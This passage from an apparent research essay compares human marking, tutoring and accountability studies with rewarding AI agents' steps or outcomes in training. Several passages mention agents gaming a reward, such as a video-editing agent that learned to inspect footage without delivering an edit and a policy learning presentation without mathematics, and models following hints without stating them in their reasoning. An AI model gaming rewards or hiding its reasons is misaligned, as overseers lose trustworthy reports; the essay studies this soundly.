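reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and MSE is the average squared error in them. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical error of 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.64) / 4 = 0.84.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues of 49 assessments found that a script has to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, repeated the analysis with 101 sets of judgements, about a quarter of them from outside education. They advise collecting ten times as many comparisons as scripts, so that each script appears about 20 times, which generally gives a reliability of at least 0.8. In Jones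 and Inglis's study, each script appeared about 10 times.

Some assessments use earlier results to choose each new pair, to avoid wasting comparisons on obvious cases. Kinnear and colleagues confirmed that this inflates the measured reliability. Among sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per script, average reliability was 0.92 with such pairing and 0.85 without it. The same inflation may occur when a developer selects the most informative pairs for labelling.

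More comparisons don't help if the judges want different things. In three of the data sets, members of the public chose between samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons. People may differ as much about how an agent should behave, such as how often it should stop to ask a question. High reliability doesn't guarantee sound judgments either, because judges who share a bias will agree with one another.

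The guideline would be expensive to follow in training. A group of eight attempts at one task contains 28 pairs, and each attempt appears in seven of them, so judging every pair once falls short of the 10 appearances needed for 0.70. For Pu and colleagues' 259,000 attempts, 20 readings each at 10 cents a reading would cost about $500,000, compared with about $25,000 for a single verdict on each. A reward model can be trained with far fewer comparisons per attempt, because it learns from all the comparisons together and training doesn't require an accurate score for each attempt.

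### Experts who skip steps

Medical schools have compared step marking with overall grades for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations, and at many of them they interview or examine an actor playing a patient. An examiner may use a checklist to tick off actions such as asking about allergies, or give a global rating of the whole performance.

In 1999, Hodges and colleagues reported that experienced doctors got higher global ratings than trainees but lower checklist scores. An expert who suspects the right diagnosis may ask only a few well-chosen questions and lose checklist marks for the ones they skip. To find out what experts do differently, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues then filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 qualified family doctors, each in two 15-minute interviews, for *The challenge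 of creating new OSCE measures* (2002).

In later research, checklist scores have often risen with training about as much as global ratings have. The 1999 result is therefore best read as a warning about checklists that reward thoroughness, rather than as evidence that step marking always misses expertise.

An agent that improves may also start to skip steps. If a judge rewards it for restating the problem, listing options and checking each file, training will preserve those habits after the agent no longer needs them. Some steps are necessary however skilled the agent is, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an account. A checklist suits those steps, as in Li and Shi's rules for phone agents. For the rest of its conduct, an overall judgement is less likely to penalise an efficient route.

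### Judging a decision after seeing the result

A judge who knows how an attempt ended may find it hard to assess the steps fairly. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988 by describing decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and varying only whether things turned out well. People rated the same decision as worse after a bad result, although the decision-maker had known the same things beforehand. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments and found the effect again.

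When reviewers label steps, an obvious precaution is to hide everything that happened after the step. At step 2 of the hotel repair, a reviewer who has seen two more tests fail will be tempted to call the rounding theory careless, though they may have found it reasonable without knowing the ending. Hiding later events also serves MONA's purpose in requiring a forecast, which is to stop shortcuts from earning later credit.

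Hiding the outcome makes some errors harder to notice. Erlwanger would have learned little about Benny's addition without knowing that 0.07 was wrong. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators official solutions for a similar reason. A developer could collect two labels for each step. Before seeing the result, the judge would record whether the step was a sensible choice, and after seeing it, whether the step was in fact a mistake.

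### Scoring a strategy from the log

When people solve problems on a computer, a program can score their method without reading an explanation. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati did this in 2015 with a task from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Pupils had to find out how three controls on an unfamiliar air conditioner affected temperature and humidity. A good strategy is to change one control at a time, and the log of each pupil's actions shows whether they did so. Pupils who used this strategy tended to do better on the task and on the problem-solving test as a whole.

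An agent's trajectory is a log of the same kind. Scoring its actions in this way would leave its private reasoning unscored, as OpenAI recommends. But the air-conditioner task has few possible actions and a strategy that experts could specify in advance, and the pupils had no reason to fake that strategy. An agent rewarded for changing one control at a time could learn to do that and ignore the results.

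### Marking someone who can practise on the marker

Several practices of human examiners would work for judging AI trajectories with little change. Developers can hide the outcome from whoever judges the steps, avoid penalising the same mistake twice, and measure how closely judges agree before training on their labels.

Evidence that a marking method is reliable transfers less well to training agents, because it comes from pupils who couldn't practise against the marker. Jones and Inglis's judges liked well-structured presentation. This preference probably did little harm, because pupils' well-presented work may often contain good mathematics too. But a policy trained on those judges' choices could learn the presentation without the mathematics, much as the video editor learned to inspect footage without delivering an edit.

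Benny came closest to this when he changed his answers to match the key, but even years of tests gave him far fewer attempts than a policy makes in training. Examiners can also set new questions for each group of candidates, whereas Pu and colleagues' agent attempted each of its 90 training tasks 2,880 times. If a marker wrongly accepts one attempt in 1,000, the agent will meet that error about three times per task, and each time training will make the agent more likely to repeat the wrongly accepted attempt.

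## Feedback on answers and on steps in human learning and decisions

Students learn more from a tutor that responds to each step than from one that only checks answers, but feedback on units smaller than a step has added little. The evidence on people who are held accountable for their decisions is less consistent. Having to justify their method helps people on some laboratory tasks, but in a ten-month forecasting contest, people judged on results did better than people judged on method.

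### Tutors that check answers and tutors that check steps

Tutoring researchers classify computer tutors by how much work a student does between the tutor's responses. An answer-based tutor responds only to the final answer. A step-based tutor lets the student enter intermediate steps and gives feedback and hints on each one. A substep-based tutor also discusses the reasoning inside a step, usually in a typed conversation. Human tutors can go into as much detail as they like.

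LearnLab's *Plateau study* describes an experiment with two versions of the physics tutor Andes. Students with the answer-only version learned whether their answer was right and got a few limited hints, such as a reminder that the units were missing. Students with the full version learned whether each step was right and could ask for a hint on it.

Many researchers expected tutoring to work better when feedback was more fine-grained. VanLehn (2011) calls this the interaction granularity hypothesis in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems). If it were true, human tutors would do better than step-based systems, which would do better than answer-based ones.

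VanLehn's review of the evidence, also from 2011, supported only the second part. He compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring, using the effect size d:

d = (average score with tutoring − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

The table gives his figures as the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports them. The last column shows where an average tutored student would rank among untutored students if scores follow a normal distribution.

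| Kind of tutoring | Effect size | Rank among untutored students |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Human | 0.79 | 79th percentile |

VanLehn concluded that substep-based tutoring was about as effective as step-based and human tutoring, a levelling off he calls the interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* describes an experiment in which three kinds of conversational tutoring and a simple step-based tutor produced similar scores, all about one standard deviation above those of students who only read a textbook.

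The figures 0.31 and 0.76 compare the two kinds of tutoring only indirectly, because each measures one kind against no tutoring. VanLehn, Milner and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, using algebra word problems. Students who used a step-based tutor, OMRaaT, scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than students who used an answer-based system built on commercial software. This supports the review, although the two systems were designed separately and probably differ in more than the size of the steps.

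A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching in 50 evaluations. The gain depended heavily on whether the test was locally written or standardised. This suggests that it matters a lot how well the test matches the teaching, so an effect size from one kind of test may not predict results on another.

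### Why finer detail added little

Human tutors don't use most of the detail available to them. VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, reports that they rarely ask questions that would reveal a student's misconceptions and usually don't know what those misconceptions are. They keep track of which correct ideas the student hasn't mastered and try to teach those.

Tutors in one experiment became more effective when researchers told them which correct ideas their students lacked. In another, researchers described the students' faulty rules in detail, but the tutors didn't change their teaching much or get better results. A diagnosis like those from Brown and Burton's system may therefore be accurate without helping the person who receives it.

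Students could also get more from a human tutor by asking questions, but they rarely do. In 28 hours of typed tutoring for a demanding medical course, they asked about 3.3 substantial questions an hour.

There is probably a simpler reason as well. If a student gets the wrong answer to a ten-step problem, the mistake could be in any of the ten steps. Step feedback narrows the search to one step. If that step contains three small inferences, discussing each one saves the student only a short search, which many students can do alone. If this explanation is right, finer feedback should help when a student can't fix a step even after learning that it is wrong.

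### When help gets in the way

According to VanLehn, tutors commonly begin by demonstrating a method, then let the student work with prompts and feedback, and withdraw this support as the student improves, often starting with the prompts. Expert tutors tend to let students do as much of the work as possible, while novice tutors sometimes prompt too much, which reduces both errors and learning.

A student's success during practice can be misleading. A student who receives a prompt before every difficult step may make no mistakes, but hasn't practised deciding what to do next. Detailed guidance can also hinder learners who already know a method, because they have to reconcile the guidance with what they would have done without it. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

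Reddig et al. (2026) compared a tutoring interface that showed the full step-by-step structure of each problem with two that changed what they displayed as students worked. Students who used either of the changing interfaces got better course grades, mainly because they completed more problems. The experiment gives a reason not to show every step by default, but it isn't clear evidence that showing the full structure made students dependent on it.

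Zhao and colleagues did something similar to withdrawing support when they reduced the weight on the video editor's step reward to zero. But they followed a fixed schedule, whereas a tutor decides when to withdraw support by watching whether the student can manage alone.

VanLehn cites Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of hundreds of feedback experiments, in which even praise had a small negative effect on performance (d = −0.17).

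### Answering for the method or for the result

Managers can hold staff to process accountability, where staff expect to explain or defend how they decided, or to outcome accountability, where they expect to be judged on their results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) summarise the usual arguments in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair to punish people for results they can't control. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people judged on method will follow approved routines and use them as an excuse for failure, instead of looking for better ones.

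Early experiments favoured process accountability. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people make probability judgements about other people's attitudes. The process group expected an interview about their method, while the outcome group could earn a bonus for accuracy. The process group's probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the judgements were right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without advice.

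Lerner and Tetlock's influential 1999 review also emphasised the benefits of process accountability. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, explains that accountability tends to improve thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it, which wins approval with less effort than careful thought. If they have already made a decision when they learn that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they have done.

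In 1992, Simonson and Staw reported that process accountability made people less likely to put more money into a failing project, while outcome accountability tended to have the opposite effect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later found neither effect in two experiments.

The benefit also seems to depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability consistently improved judgements in the simpler tasks, where each clue contributes separately, as when age and mileage each reduce the price of a used car by a fixed amount. The advantage disappeared in more complex tasks, where the effect of one clue depends on the others. Patil and colleagues say that outcome accountability improved performance on the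 complex tasks, but de Langhe and colleagues don't claim this in their own summary.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports the null result in its title. It also describes evidence that people who must justify their judgements use irrelevant as well as relevant information. A judge who rewards thorough explanations could encourage a person or a policy to do the same.

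Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply to real workplaces. In most experiments, people judged on their process didn't know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had a reason to think broadly. Employees usually do know, and may follow the approved method even if it is poor. Sluga notes that when experimenters prescribed a method that didn't suit the task, people judged on outcomes did better.

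The experimental instructions may also have differed in tone. Being invited to an interview about your reasoning suggests that someone values your opinion, but a bonus for accuracy doesn't. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from being treated with respect. Sluga's own experiments, on learning from clues, insight problems and choosing a decision strategy, were more favourable to outcome accountability than earlier research had been.

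### A ten-month forecasting contest

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both kinds of accountability over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be judged on accuracy, on method, or on both equally. The volunteers estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their estimates until each question closed. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting practice.

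Accuracy was measured with the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over the possible answers of (probability given − truth)²

The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and its true value, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave 75% to the correct answer would score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and one who gave it 50% would score 0.5.

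The score for method ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four counts: forecasts per question, links in each written explanation, clicks on news stories and comments written. Chang and colleagues chose these because such counts had predicted accuracy in the contest's first three years. The other half came from ratings by fellow forecasters. About 11 of them rated each explanation for its usefulness and its application of the training, without seeing the writer's probability.

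Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging the forecasts in each one and scoring the average. The last column below converts each score into a probability. A forecaster who gave that probability to the correct answer of every yes-or-no question would get the same score.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
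| Method | 0.330 | 59% |
| Method and accuracy | 0.297 | 61% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |

The difference was smaller among individuals. People judged on method scored about 0.018 worse than people judged on accuracy, and the two groups did not differ reliably on a second measure of accuracy. They did about equally well on questions early in the contest, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. Individuals judged on both did as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

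In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were also more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. The practices may have partly reflected skill or interest, which scoring them couldn't create. Training an agent to imitate the habits of successful attempts carries the same risk. Deliberate gaming is a less likely explanation for the automatic half of the score, because forecasters didn't know exactly what it counted.

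The groups also received different feedback. The accuracy group got a new score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The method group got a score and examples of good explanations once a month. This group learned how each question turned out but didn't see their own Brier scores until the contest ended. Faster or more relevant information may explain part of the gap. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system and that better guidelines might have changed the result.

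Judging the method improved the explanations, in that they persuaded readers more often. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they read an explanation from the method group, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the accuracy group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

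The contest gave people many questions with clear answers, which makes it easier to learn from results. In the studies in *Accounting for the Situational Context of Accountability* (2017), accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### Whether asking for the steps changes them

Judging people's steps usually requires asking them to describe those steps, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right, though none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out a plausible reason for what they did instead of observing the real one. Language models can similarly follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

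Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that critics were treating very different kinds of report as the same. A person who thinks aloud says whatever comes to mind while working, whereas someone explaining a choice has to look for reasons and may bring in information that played no part in it. Ericsson and Simon considered thinking aloud much better evidence.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. Thinking aloud made people slower but on average didn't change how well they performed. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing tended to perform better than people who worked in silence. Explaining can therefore be a good way to learn, but the explanation doesn't show how the person would have worked if they hadn't been asked for one.

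Explaining doesn't always help. Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that people who analysed their reasons for liking different jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who simply rated them. They may have looked for the jam they could best justify rather than the best one. Describing a face can also make it harder to recognise later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) contrasts the procedures that produce this effect with thinking aloud, in which people express their thoughts freely.

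Sluga cites a related result by Eskenazi, who gave people three words and asked for a fourth that linked them. People who expected to justify their method did worse than people who faced no accountability. This comparison doesn't show whether outcome accountability would have done less harm.

### What applies to a policy in training

The advantage of step-based tutoring comes largely from showing students where they made a mistake, and a policy can use that information too. But a step-based tutor also gives hints, and a student who sees a step marked wrong can work out what to do instead, whereas GRPO gives a policy only a number. The interaction plateau therefore gives developers little reason to assume that feedback finer than a step would be useless to a policy.

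The tone of an experimenter's instructions and a forecaster's fear of blame have no counterpart in a numerical reward. Stress may not explain the human results anyway. In the only study Sluga knows of that measured it, people reported similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Moving towards the audience's opinion can have a counterpart, because it requires only an audience with stable preferences and a reward for satisfying them, and a policy that makes thousands of attempts against one reward model has both.

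Thinking aloud and explaining affect people partly because human attention is limited, so searching for reasons takes attention away from the task. A language model can store intermediate results in the text it writes, so asking it to write more may give it more room to work. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, however, written reasoning helped on only some puzzles.
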